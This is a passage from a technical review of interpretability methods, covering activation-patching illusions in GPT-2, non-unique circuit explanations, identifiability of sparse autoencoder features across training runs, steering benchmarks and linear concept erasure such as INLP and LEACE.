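Patching from (1, 0) into (0, 0) along the first axis gives (1, 0), which leaves the output unchanged because nothing reads that coordinate. Patching along the second axis changes nothing, because both inputs have a 0 there. But along the diagonal, v = (1, 1)/√2, the dot product is 1/√2 and the patched activation is

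(0, 0) + (1/√2) × (1, 1)/√2 = (0.5, 0.5).

The second coordinate now has a value it never takes in an ordinary run, and the later layers respond to it. If they multiply it by 2, the output rises by 1, as it might if the concept had changed. Patching the whole plane gives (1, 0) again and has no effect, even though patching only the line inside it does.

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) call the first coordinate causally disconnected and the second dormant. They call the result an interpretability illusion because the patch appears to show where the network represents the concept. In patching, unlike in steering, adding a null-space vector to the direction can change the output, because it changes the measured difference between the inputs.

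They found this effect in GPT-2 Small, on sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and "John gave a bottle of milk to". The correct next word is "Mary", the name that appears only once. According to an earlier analysis by Kevin Wang and colleagues, attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and heads in later layers use this signal to pick the other name. The MLP of layer 8, a block that processes each token separately, sits between these two groups of heads and contributes little to the task. It computes 3,072 numbers, which a matrix maps to the 768 coordinates of the residual stream, so the matrix has a null space of at least 2,304 dimensions.

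Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find two directions for name position, one in the MLP's 3,072 activations and one in the residual stream after layer 8. They patched along each direction between sentences that differed only in the order of the names, and measured how much this reduced the correct name's lead in score over the wrong name. A reduction of 100 percent means the two scores are equal on average, and a negative reduction means the lead grew.

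| What they patched | Reduction in the score difference | Answers that switched to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its null-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without the part that three name-copying heads ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

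The direction in the MLP had a much larger effect than the whole MLP, but it lost most of that effect when its null-space part was removed. The direction in the residual stream kept nearly all its effect in the equivalent test. Overfitting is an unlikely explanation, because the test sentences used different names, objects and templates from the training sentences. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with a stronger effect after they replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers, so the result doesn't depend on anything the MLP had learned.

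In GPT-2 XL, directions that changed single facts, such as moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome, also stopped working without their null-space parts. Patches of this kind are closely related to ROME, a method that edits a fact by making a small change to one MLP's weights. This would explain an earlier finding that ROME can edit facts in layers that do not appear to store them.

### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". Their main argument uses a toy network from Makelov and colleagues' paper. The network turns a number x into the activation (x, 0, x) and adds twice the second coordinate to the third, so it outputs x. Makelov and colleagues consider the third axis the genuine route and (1, 1, 0)/√2 an illusory one. Patching along either direction changes the output to the source's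 value.

Wu and colleagues apply the null-space test to the third axis. Removing the null-space part of (0, 0, 1) leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with that vector from an input of 5 into an input of 1 gives 1.8, whereas the original direction gives 5. Only 20 percent of the effect remains, so the direction that was supposed to be genuine fails the test.

This figure depends on keeping the shortened vector at length 0.45, but Makelov and colleagues define patching for unit vectors. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling the vector would make the loss even larger, but at unit length the patch gives 5, the full effect. The test fails to identify the "illusory" direction in either case. Without rescaling, that direction keeps 40 percent of its effect, more than the genuine one does, and with rescaling both keep their full effect. The toy network's output is a single number, so all directions lie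 along the same line once their null-space parts are removed. GPT-2's MLP has 768 outputs, so the test is more informative there.

The toy network also illustrates a deeper difficulty, which Makelov and colleagues acknowledge. We can describe the same activations with the perpendicular axes

(−1, 1, −2)/√6, (−1, 1, 1)/√3 and (1, 1, 0)/√2.

The first new coordinate varies but does not affect the output, the second is always 0, and the third carries x to the output. The "illusory" direction is now the genuine one, and the old third axis is a mixture of a disconnected direction and a dormant one. In fact, patching works perfectly along any unit vector v for which

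(v · (1, 0, 1)) × (v · (0, 2, 1)) = 1,

and these vectors form a curve on the sphere. Patching results alone can't single out one of them. Makelov and colleagues reply that the ambiguity is smaller in a real transformer, because a similar change of axes would have to mix an MLP's activations with those of other components that do different jobs.

Wu and colleagues also object to the experiments. They regard an interchange accuracy of 4.2 percent as a failure to find any structure, since GPT-2 gets 91.6 percent of these sentences right and their own studies often reach much higher values. They also point out that the score difference can halve while the model's behaviour hardly changes, for example if the probability of the correct name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. In GPT-2, however, the correct name was initially about 33 times as probable as the wrong one. Reducing the score difference by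 46.7 percent would lower that ratio to about 6, a considerable change even though the answer stays the same.

The objection to the experiment on facts is stronger. The search found each direction from a single pair of facts, so it could overfit, and the implied algorithm only returns the source's answer. It isn't surprising that a direction with thousands of adjustable numbers can do this for one pair.

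When Wu and colleagues repeated the name experiment, they measured 70 percent accuracy in the residual stream and 4 percent in the MLP, close to the original values. The dispute is therefore over how to interpret the measurements. One possible interpretation is that the MLP contains the signal twice, in two subspaces whose effects cancel. In the two-coordinate example, (1, 0) is the sum of (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5). These components push the second coordinate in opposite directions, and patching along the diagonal changes only one of them.

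Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely. Their argument implies that almost any MLP between two communicating components has such a pair of subspaces, whatever its weights, and they doubt that exact cancellation is so common. Wu and colleagues would consider such a pair an interesting discovery about the network. *Position* (2026), which asks researchers to state the assumptions behind causal claims, lists the absence of dormant parallel circuits among the assumptions of activation patching.

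### Counting the explanations of a small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to list the candidate explanations. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons and computes exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. In one strategy, they looked for circuits (parts of the network that still give the right answers when everything else is deleted) and then interpreted each neuron as a logic gate. In the other, they started with an algorithm such as "a or b, but not both a and b" and looked for groups of neurons that matched its variables with perfect interchange accuracy.

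| What might have been unique | Result for exclusive-or |
|---|---|
| The circuit | 85 circuits made no errors |
| The interpretation of a given circuit | 535.8 consistent interpretations on average |
| The algorithm | Both algorithms tested had perfect alignments |
| The location of a given algorithm | 159 perfect alignments for the two algorithms together |

A circuit can have several consistent interpretations, even if it is a single neuron. Suppose a neuron computes a + b, so that its value is 0 when both inputs are false, 1 when only one is true and 2 when both are true. If we count values above 0.5 as true, the neuron computes "a or b", and if we count values above 1.5 as true, it computes "a and b".

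The last row means that at least one of the two algorithms fitted the network in 80 or more ways. Méloux and colleagues list 56 formulas for exclusive-or that a network of this depth could implement, so there were many other algorithms to try. But the totals include explanations that differ only slightly. The same algorithm found in two places in the network counts as two incompatible explanations, and two circuits may differ by one unnecessary neuron.

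As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect alignments from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 percent of the networks had exactly one alignment. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the ambiguity, but only up to about four gates.

These networks are far simpler than a language model. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem could be less serious at larger scales, but think this would need to be demonstrated. They found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested real models and found that alternative circuits were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident.

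### Alignment maps without limits

DAS only rotates activations, so it assumes that the network stores each variable in a linear subspace. Causal abstraction, the theory behind DAS, allows any reversible alignment map, including a highly non-linear one. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without further restrictions on the map, essentially any algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with any network that solves it.

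The theorem assumes that different inputs always give different activations and that, for every output, each layer has some activation that produces it. A sufficiently flexible map can then identify the input from the activation and calculate the algorithm's variable itself, which the network is supposed to do. The map puts this variable in one coordinate and records the input in the others. A patch combines the source's variable with the base's other coordinates. If this combination never occurs in an ordinary run, the reverse map can send it to any activation that gives the required output.

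Experiments showed that training can find such maps. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters on a version of the Mary and John task. Only the two larger models learned the task, but non-linear maps perfectly aligned the proposed algorithm with randomly initialised models of every size. Linear maps also came close to perfect alignment with the fully trained 410-million-parameter model, but earlier in the model's training their accuracy roughly followed its performance on the task.

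A perfect score with a random network can't be evidence that the network implements the algorithm. However, the non-linear maps failed on test sentences with names that had not appeared in training, so a stricter test would have exposed them. Flexible probes raise a similar problem, and Sutter and colleagues note that research on probes never produced an agreed way to balance accuracy against complexity.

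Some empirical evidence supports restricting the map to be linear. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) states that there is no known case of a pretrained language model representing a causal variable non-linearly, although some variables, such as the days of the week, need more than one dimension. But linear maps can also give misleading results.

In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) consider a model that correctly chooses "is" for singular subjects and "are" for plural ones. Suppose one coordinate of its activation is −1 for a masculine subject and 1 for a feminine one, and another is −1 for singular and 1 for plural. "The man" then has activation (−1, −1) and "the woman" has (1, −1). Patching from "the woman" into "the man" along the diagonal (1, 1) gives (0, 0), which puts the number coordinate halfway between singular and plural. A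 general linear map can use one vector r to measure the difference between the activations and another vector d to move the activation, provided that r · d = 1. With r = (1, 0) and d = (1, 1), the patched activation is (1, 1), so the model predicts "are" and gender appears to control the number of the verb.

In this example, running the model without a patch would reveal the mistake, because the model then continues "The woman next to the counter" with "is". Sutter and colleagues report that DAS found similar false features in real models on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. The direction that changes the output is active in ordinary runs, but for a different concept, whereas the one in the GPT-2 experiment was dormant.

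Allowing only rotations would force r and d to be the same, but would make the result depend on the network's coordinates. An invertible change of coordinates A turns a patch with the single vector v into one that measures with A⁻ᵀv and moves along Av. Allowing every invertible linear map removes this dependence but also admits more false features.

### What an explanation is for

Méloux and colleagues describe a pragmatic view on which an explanation may not need to be unique, as long as it lets people predict and control the model. They see Wu and colleagues' defence of DAS as partly an argument of this kind. Physics has a precedent, since the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics use different basic quantities but predict the same experimental results.

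This view requires researchers to say which predictions they need. The DAS direction in GPT-2's MLP predicted the effect of patching new sentences along the same direction. But patching the whole MLP made the model slightly more confident in the right name, which would surprise someone who had concluded from the direction that the MLP supplies the name signal and so expected a similar effect. Unlike the two versions of mechanics, explanations of a network that agree on one kind of intervention can disagree on another.

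Others want an explanation to provide understanding, so they see a serious problem if two different algorithms fit equally well. Méloux and colleagues doubt that preferring the simplest explanation would solve it. In their experiments, simplicity did not single out one candidate, and they question whether one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation. They also accept that a unique explanation may be impossible to get without unrealistic assumptions.

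Their third suggestion is to require an explanation to meet several complementary criteria, as Martina Vilas and colleagues proposed in 2024. For example, an explanation might also have to account for the parts of the network it leaves out. The cases above support using more than one test. Testing on unfamiliar names exposed the non-linear maps but not the direction in GPT-2's MLP. Patching the whole MLP did expose that direction. More than one explanation may still pass any given set of tests, but each additional test can rule some out.

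Some conclusions hold for every direction along which a patch succeeds. A patch along v can work only if v · (h_s − h_b) is not zero and moving the activation along v changes the output. A successful patch therefore establishes that the two inputs differ at that layer and that some change there can produce the predicted output. It doesn't establish that the difference normally causes that output. For the residual stream, Makelov and colleagues had separate evidence that it does. The direction from DAS had a cosine of 0.78 with the direction that most affects which name the later heads attend to, and the earlier heads that signal name position write to it.

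## Sparse dictionaries and what can fix individual directions

Contrasts, principal components and patching experiments often determine a subspace without determining any axes within it. To single out individual directions, researchers need a further assumption about the features. The most common is sparsity, which means that only a few of a network's features are active at once. Sparsity fixes individual directions under known conditions, but the autoencoders that researchers train on language models may not meet those conditions. Two training runs on the same data often give different directions.

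### Rotating an autoencoder's coordinates

An autoencoder converts an activation h into a list of numbers called a code, and then rebuilds the activation from the code. Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, analyse a linear version. The code is z = Wᵀh and the rebuilt activation is Wz, where the k columns of W are perpendicular unit vectors. Replacing W by WQ, for any rotation Q, gives

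(WQ)(WQ)ᵀh = WQQᵀWᵀh = WWᵀh.

The rotated autoencoder reconstructs every activation exactly as the original does, so both have the same reconstruction error. Training therefore determines the subspace that the columns span, but not the individual columns.

The code does change, from z to Qᵀz. A linear probe on the whole code can compensate, as with other changes of coordinates, but a probe on a single coordinate may fail. Gupte and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they trained Pythia-160M, a small language model, for five rounds, each on text from the previous version. Adapting a sparse autoencoder to each new version largely restored the reconstruction. Probes on the full code also recovered, but probes on the few most useful coordinates did not. In a larger model, Gemma-2-2B, the effect varied between layers and measures.

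### What a sparsity penalty adds

A sparse autoencoder also limits or penalises how much of the code is active. One common penalty is the L1 norm, the sum of the code's absolute values. The code (1, 0) has an L1 norm of 1. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees changes the code to (0.71, −0.71) and raises the norm to 1.41, although both codes reconstruct the same activation.

Whether the penalty fixes the axes for a whole dataset depends on how the codes are distributed.

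| Distribution of codes | Average L1 norm on the original axes | After turning the axes by 45° |
|---|---|---|
| (±1, 0) and (0, ±1), equally often | 1 | 1.41 |
| Two independent Gaussian factors with variance 1 | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| Points spread evenly around a circle of radius 1 | 1.27 | 1.27 |
| (±1, ±1), all four equally often | 2 | 1.41 |

In the first row, the penalty identifies the original axes up to order and sign. Principal components could not identify them, because the variance is the same in every direction. The Gaussian and circular distributions look the same from every angle, so the penalty does not favour any axes. In the last row, both factors are always active, and the penalty selects axes that would be stable across training runs but do not match the factors that generated the data.

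### When a sparse dictionary is unique

A sparse dictionary represents an activation as h = Dz, where each column of D is a direction and at most m entries of z are nonzero. D can have many more columns than h has dimensions.

Suppose that D is known. Two different codes for the same activation would differ by a vector with at most 2m nonzero entries that D maps to zero. This is impossible if every set of 2m columns is linearly independent. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) states the condition as spark(D) > 2m, where the spark is the smallest number of columns that are linearly dependent. For example, the directions

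d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (1, 1)/√2

have a spark of 3. If only one is active at a time, the code is unique. If two can be active, the activation (2, 1) is both 2d₁ + d₂ and d₁ + √2d₃.

The spark of a large dictionary is impractical to compute, so researchers often use its coherence μ, the largest absolute cosine between two columns. A classical result guarantees that a code with m active features is unique if m < (1 + 1/μ)/2. This condition is very restrictive for real dictionaries. An autoencoder for GPT-2 might have 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions, with 64 active at once. Some pair of directions must have an absolute cosine of at least 0.035, however evenly they are spread, so the result can guarantee uniqueness for at most 14 active features. Codes with 64 active features could still be unique in practice, because the guarantee covers the worst case.

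Learning D from the activations also requires sufficiently varied codes. If two features always occur together in the same proportion, a single direction can replace both. *BLISS* (2026) reviews results for dictionaries with no more directions than dimensions. If the codes meet certain geometric conditions, every solution matches the true dictionary except for the order and scale of its columns. Giving each column unit length leaves only the order and sign undetermined, and sparse autoencoders usually fix the sign too by allowing only non-negative codes.

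*Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* also describes a uniqueness result for TopK autoencoders, which keep only the k largest entries of each code. The result requires exact sparsity and zero reconstruction error, but autoencoders trained on language models always leave some error.

### Why a real autoencoder can miss the conditions

Classical methods search for the best sparse code for each activation separately. A sparse autoencoder instead uses an encoder to compute each entry of the code (called a latent) from one weighted sum and a simple threshold. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that such a nearly linear encoder is not expressive enough to find the solutions the theory covers.

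For example, suppose only one of the directions d₁, d₂ and d₃ is active at a time, with varying strength a, and the encoder sets negative sums to zero. The third latent should equal a when the activation is (a, a)/√2 and zero when it is (a, 0) or (0, a). To equal a at every strength, the latent needs an offset of zero and two weights that sum to √2. At least one of those weights is positive, so the latent also activates for d₁ or d₂. A TopK encoder that keeps only the largest entry avoids this error, but harder cases remain.

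Features that overlap in meaning cause a different problem. Suppose "begins with L" has the direction (1, 0) and "lion" has (0, 1), so the activation for the word "lion" is (1, 1). The correct code uses two latents and has an L1 norm of 2. A single latent along (1, 1)/√2 can reconstruct the same activation with a norm of 1.41, so an L1 penalty favours it. The latent for "begins with L" then stays inactive on "lion", which researchers call absorption. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) credits earlier work with tracing absorption to the combination of sparsity and hierarchy.

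The researcher also chooses the number of latents, and larger dictionaries tend to replace one general feature with several specific ones, which is called feature splitting. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) proves that an L1 penalty can encourage splitting even when the dictionary already contains a perfect basis for the feature's subspace. If the activations are spread evenly over a circle or sphere and the penalty is not too large, adding any other direction in that subspace lowers the average loss. The proof doesn't apply to TopK autoencoders.

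An autoencoder must split a feature that occupies a plane, such as the circle of weekdays, if it can use only one latent at a time for that feature. Covering a circle to within 10 percent of its radius takes 16 directions, even if each can have positive or negative strength, and covering it to within 1 percent takes 158. With two latents active, two directions would be enough. Dalili and Mahdavi show that for a feature of dimension D and at most k active latents, with k below D, the number of directions needed grows at least in proportion to (1/ε)^((D−k)/k) as the permitted error ε shrinks. For a four-dimensional feature and one active latent, a tenfold smaller error requires about a thousand times as many directions.

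### Agreement between training runs

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders on one layer of Pythia-160M. Each had 32,768 latents and saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only the random starting weights differed. Paulo and Belrose paired the latents one to one and counted a pair as shared if the two encoder vectors had a cosine of at least 0.7 with each other, and the two decoder vectors did too. The decoder vectors are the directions in the dictionary. Although this threshold was lenient, allowing an angle of about 45 degrees, only 42 percent of latents were shared. For autoencoders with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 percent.

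Even with seven more autoencoders trained on Pythia, for nine in total, about 35 percent of the latents in each had no counterpart in any of the others. Overlap fell as dictionaries grew and as more latents could be active at once, and it rose with longer training. It was also higher among autoencoders with an L1 penalty than among TopK ones. Some unmatched latents still had clear interpretations, such as abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations.

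Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to local optima, which are solutions that no small change to the weights can improve. A single best dictionary might therefore exist even though training rarely finds it, so their result doesn't prove that the activations leave the dictionary undetermined. Agreement between runs wouldn't prove a dictionary correct either, because every run could absorb "begins with L" into "lion" in the same way.

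Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK autoencoders on GPT-2 and measured how often each feature reappeared across runs. The average was about 75 percent, but most features recurred either in nearly every run or in almost none. This average isn't directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's figures, because the model, layer and dictionary size differ. Stable features were active on 0.44 percent of tokens on average and unstable ones on 0.18 percent. Removing stable features harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Automatic descriptions mentioned word fragments for 38.9 percent of unstable features and 11.3 percent of stable ones.

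The unstable directions differed from run to run, but Gerasimov and colleagues report that together they spanned similar subspaces. They conclude that much of the disagreement comes from choosing different axes for the same region. The abstract also describes a synthetic test in which autoencoders recovered the correct subspace but not the individual features. However, the shared subspaces in GPT-2 were large, with an effective dimension of 59 to 65 percent of the full space, or about 450 to 500 dimensions. A random subspace of that size would contain about 60 percent of a typical vector's squared length, so an overlap is informative only if it clearly exceeds this level.

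A protein model provides some contrary evidence. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, identified five latents that matched known functional sites, including four for zinc-binding sites. All five, though a small sample, were unstable across training runs, so discarding unstable features would have removed them all. They also compared the subspaces spanned by each latent and others active at the same time. The average overlap was only 0.13, compared with 0.36 for latents that detect particular amino acids.

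Gerasimov and colleagues also collected features from many runs and built new autoencoders from those that reappeared most often. After brief further training, the new autoencoders reconstructed activations nearly as well as the originals. Selecting stable features therefore need not make reconstruction much less accurate, but a feature's recurrence doesn't show that the model uses it. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) suggests reporting how many matched pairs pass a test of their effect on the output, as well as how many have similar directions. In DINOv2, a vision model, the share of pairs that passed rose from layer 6 to layer 11.

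### Other ways to fix the axes

Sparsity is one of several assumptions that can rule out a rotation. Independent component analysis assumes instead that the activations are a linear mixture of independent factors, at most one of them Gaussian. Under these assumptions it identifies each factor's direction up to order and scale, because mixing independent factors tends to make them look more Gaussian. For example, it finds the correct axes for the codes (±1, ±1), where the L1 penalty gave the wrong ones. On the original axes, the average fourth power of each coordinate is 1. After the axes turn by 45 degrees, each coordinate takes the values −1.41, 0 and 1.41. Its variance is still 1, but its average fourth power is 2, which is closer to the Gaussian value of 3, so the method selects the original axes.

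If all the factors are Gaussian with equal variance, no property of their distribution can reveal a rotation. *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) confirmed that FastICA, a standard algorithm for independent component analysis, left such factors mixed.

Data from more than one environment can separate even Gaussian factors. Suppose h = Az, where the columns of A are the factors' directions, and the factors are uncorrelated in both environments. Each factor has variance 1 in the first environment and variance r_i in the second. The two covariance matrices are Σ₁ = AAᵀ and Σ₂ = A diag(r₁, r₂, …)Aᵀ, so

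Σ₂Σ₁⁻¹ = A diag(r₁, r₂, …)A⁻¹.

The eigenvectors of this matrix are the columns of A. For example, if the directions are (1, 0) and (1, 1), and the second factor's variance rises from 1 to 4, the matrix has rows (1, 3) and (0, 4). Its eigenvectors are then (1, 0) and (1, 1). The directions are identified up to order and scale if the ratios r_i all differ. If two factors change by the same ratio, only the plane spanned by their directions is identified. Unlike principal components, these eigenvectors transform as displacements under any invertible change of coordinates.

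If an intervention changes one factor and leaves the others alone, the difference between the activations before and after it gives that factor's direction. Mueller and colleagues list theoretical results for interventions and for multiple environments, but note that the methods in this research generally learn a representation from scratch. Interpretability starts from a trained network. In ordinary text, topic and sentiment are usually correlated, and it is hard to change one property of a sentence without changing others.

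Paired data can work under a weaker assumption. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025), by Shruti Joshi and colleagues, trains autoencoders on the difference in activations between paired texts. The two texts can differ in several unknown concepts, as long as most pairs differ in only a few. This assumption can be more plausible than assuming that concepts are rarely present. For example, every sentence with a finite verb has a tense, but many pairs of sentences share the same tense.

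With suitable pairs, the method identifies each concept's shift up to order and scale. Joshi and colleagues explain that identifying the shifts only up to an invertible linear map would not be enough for steering, because each learned vector could then be a mixture, such as "more formal and in French", and adding it would change every concept in it. Mueller and colleagues tested the method on Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, where it was usually among the best unsupervised methods at identifying known concepts.

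In the most recent proposal, Zheng and colleagues start with a representation that matches the true factors except for an unknown rotation. They choose the rotation for which the matrix of derivatives of the observations with respect to the factors has the fewest nonzero entries. Their condition, Structural Diversity, is that no two factors affect exactly the same set of observed variables.

Suppose the observations are x₁ = z₁ and x₂ = z₁² + z₂. The derivatives with respect to z₁ and z₂ are (1, 0) for x₁ and (2z₁, 1) for x₂, so three of the four are nonzero. Any rotation that mixes z₁ and z₂ makes all four nonzero for most inputs. The theorem also needs a condition that excludes exact cancellation. If x₂ were z₁ + z₂, a 45-degree rotation would turn its derivatives from (1, 1) into (1.41, 0) while making both derivatives of x₁ nonzero. The total would still be three, so counting nonzero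 derivatives would not detect the rotation.

Under both conditions, the method identifies every factor up to order and sign, even if all the factors are Gaussian. If two factors have the same footprint, it recovers only the plane they span. Experiments on simulated data and rendered images closely matched these results. Zheng and colleagues did not test the method on language models, and it is unclear which observed variables would replace pixels for text.

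### Tests on known concepts

Mueller and colleagues compared several methods on generated sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. For each concept, they found the latent whose activity correlated with it most. Linear probes trained on the labels did considerably better than sparse autoencoders, except when two concepts were almost perfectly correlated in the training data. Most latents responded to only one concept, but each concept was spread over several latents, and predicting it as well as possible generally took about ten.

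They then steered the model with the top latent for each concept. They defined selectivity as the effect on the intended concept divided by the total effect on all the others. Average selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.84 across models and methods, so the intended effect was on average smaller than the combined side effects. For some concepts it was larger, with selectivity as high as 1.29. Selectivity may be low partly because the measure adds up small effects on many concepts, or because the intervention was strong, setting each latent to five times its highest normal value.

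When Mueller and colleagues steered two latents together, the effects added up, so interactions between latents cannot explain the side effects. A more likely explanation is that the encoder detects a concept with a readout vector, while steering adds the decoder's direction as a displacement. To avoid side effects, that displacement would have to be perpendicular to the later readout vectors for every other concept, which accurate detection doesn't guarantee. Mueller and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Dana Arad and co-authors, which found that the latents that detect a concept in the input hardly overlap with those that control it in the output.

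In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested 500 concepts on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They took the concepts from published descriptions of sparse autoencoder latents and trained the other methods on 144 labelled examples per concept. The detection score is the probability that a text with the concept ranks above one without it, so 0.5 is chance. The steering score runs from 0 to 2 and combines the presence of the concept, fluency and relevance to the instruction.

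| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Autoencoder latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Autoencoder latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| First principal component | 0.652 | 0.105 |

Difference of means was among the best methods for detection, and sparse autoencoders were not competitive on either task. However, most of the autoencoders' deficit in detection disappeared when Wu and colleagues used the labelled examples to choose a latent. The dictionary often contained a useful direction with an inaccurate description. Counting words scored 0.914, so many of these concepts were easy to detect without looking inside the model.

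The linear probe and the difference of means detected almost equally well, but the difference of means steered more than twice as well. This is consistent with the distinction between filters and patterns in truth probes. Choosing an autoencoder latent for its detection accuracy did not improve steering. The title of Arad and co-authors' study, *SAEs are good for steering if you select the right features*, suggests that a latent chosen for its effect on the output would do better.

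The benchmark does not test whether a direction is unique. Labels avoid the rotation problem by specifying a contrast, whereas a sparse autoencoder must find directions without information about which contrasts matter.

### Dictionaries of subspaces

Dalili and Mahdavi's subspace-aware autoencoder divides the latents into groups, each with its own subspace, instead of assigning one direction to each feature. For every activation, it keeps the groups with the largest codes and sets the rest to zero. It applies no sparsity penalty within a group, but a separate penalty encourages groups to use no more dimensions than they need.

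For a single feature spread evenly over a sphere, the best solution provably uses one group and recovers the feature's subspace, but the axes within the group remain arbitrary. The proof doesn't cover activations that combine several features, as those in a language model normally do.

On GPT-2, they compared 4,096 groups of six latents with standard autoencoders that had the same total number of directions. A "family" in the table is a set of related concepts, such as weekdays, countries or colours.

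| Measure | Best standard autoencoder | Subspace-aware autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Model's predictive performance kept after reconstruction | 99.7% | 98.7% |
| Full absorption of first-letter features | 21.4% | 8.7% |
| Average absorption of concept families | 46.4% | 23.9% |
| Accuracy in identifying the member of a family | 68.9% | 86.2% |
| Score for automatic descriptions | 88.4% | 83.2% |

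The improvement for families depended on group width. With two latents per group instead of six, the absorption of families rose to 43.4 percent. But a wide group can combine features that may be separate in the model. One group in GPT-2 responded to days, months, years and seasons, which occupied different regions of the same six-dimensional space.

Some of these results do not depend on the axes within a group. The absorption score for families uses the group's whole contribution to the rebuilt activation, which stays the same when the group's coordinates rotate. Removing a group's subspace from the activations also has the same effect whichever axes describe it. In Mistral 7B, removing the subspace of the group that best detected months lowered the probability of a month name from 86.1 to 40.9 percent where one was expected, while removing a random subspace left it at 86.1 percent. The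 model evidently relies on that subspace to predict months, although the remaining 40.9 percent means that the information is also present elsewhere or can be recovered in later layers. Neither the experiment nor the theorem gives a meaning to any single latent in the group.

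## Erasing a concept and moving a probe between models

Dalili and Mahdavi removed Mistral's months subspace without choosing axes within it. Other researchers have worked out exactly which subspace to remove so that no linear probe can detect a concept such as gender. A subspace is also enough to move a set of probes from one language model to another. A recent method divides a model's whole activation space into subspaces without labels.

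### Removing gender one probe at a time

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection to remove information such as gender from text representations. The method trains a linear probe to predict the concept, then projects the probe's weight vector out of every activation so that the probe can no longer predict it. It repeats this with new probes trained on the projected activations until no new probe does better than guessing the most common label. Each weight vector is perpendicular to all the earlier ones, so with two labels, n rounds remove n dimensions.

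The researchers tested the method on GloVe, an older system that gives each word one fixed vector. They labelled 7,500 words as male-biased and 7,500 as female-biased according to their position along the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she". A linear probe could separate the two groups perfectly at first, but its accuracy fell to 54.4 percent after ten rounds and 49.3 percent after 35. Removing ten hand-picked differences, such as "woman" minus "man", reduced it only to 80.7 percent. Those ten included the difference between "she" and "he", so other directions still predicted the labels well after the researchers had removed the one that defined them.

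Ravfogel and colleagues concluded that dozens to hundreds of perpendicular directions span the gender subspace. But the number of rounds can exceed the number of dimensions that need to be removed. In the earlier example of filters and patterns, where the class means differ by δ = (1, 0) and the coordinates have a correlation of 0.9 within each class, the best probe's weights are proportional to (1, −0.9). Projecting out this direction leaves a difference of (0.45, 0.50) between the class means, so a second probe still reaches about 60 percent accuracy. Removing the second probe's direction too deletes the whole plane. Projecting out δ instead would remove all the information about the class in one step and keep the second coordinate.

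A probe along any direction that isn't perpendicular to δ gives the two classes different average scores, so almost every direction predicts gender to some extent. A successful probe's weight vector therefore isn't necessarily the gender direction, and finding a second, perpendicular probe that works doesn't show that the model stores gender twice. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) found in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* that projecting out a single difference of means removed gender information about as well as 35 rounds of the iterative method, and changed fewer of the nearest neighbours of randomly chosen words.

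### The condition for linear erasure

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, prove exactly when linear probes fail. Let the label y be 0 or 1, and let p be the proportion of examples with y = 1. The best constant guess gives every example probability p. This is a logistic probe with w = 0, and the gradient of its average loss with respect to w is

E[(p − y)h] = −Cov(h, y) = −p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀),

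where μ₁ and μ₀ are the class means. Cov(h, y) is the cross-covariance, which lists the covariance of each activation coordinate with the label. If it isn't zero, a small step against the gradient lowers the loss, so some linear probe beats the constant guess.

Suppose the cross-covariance is zero, so that both classes have the same mean μ. A linear probe's average score is then w · μ + b for both classes. For a convex loss such as logistic loss, the average loss within a class is at least the loss at the class's average score, so giving every example the score w · μ + b would do at least as well as the probe. Linear probes therefore fail to beat the best constant guess exactly when the cross-covariance is zero.

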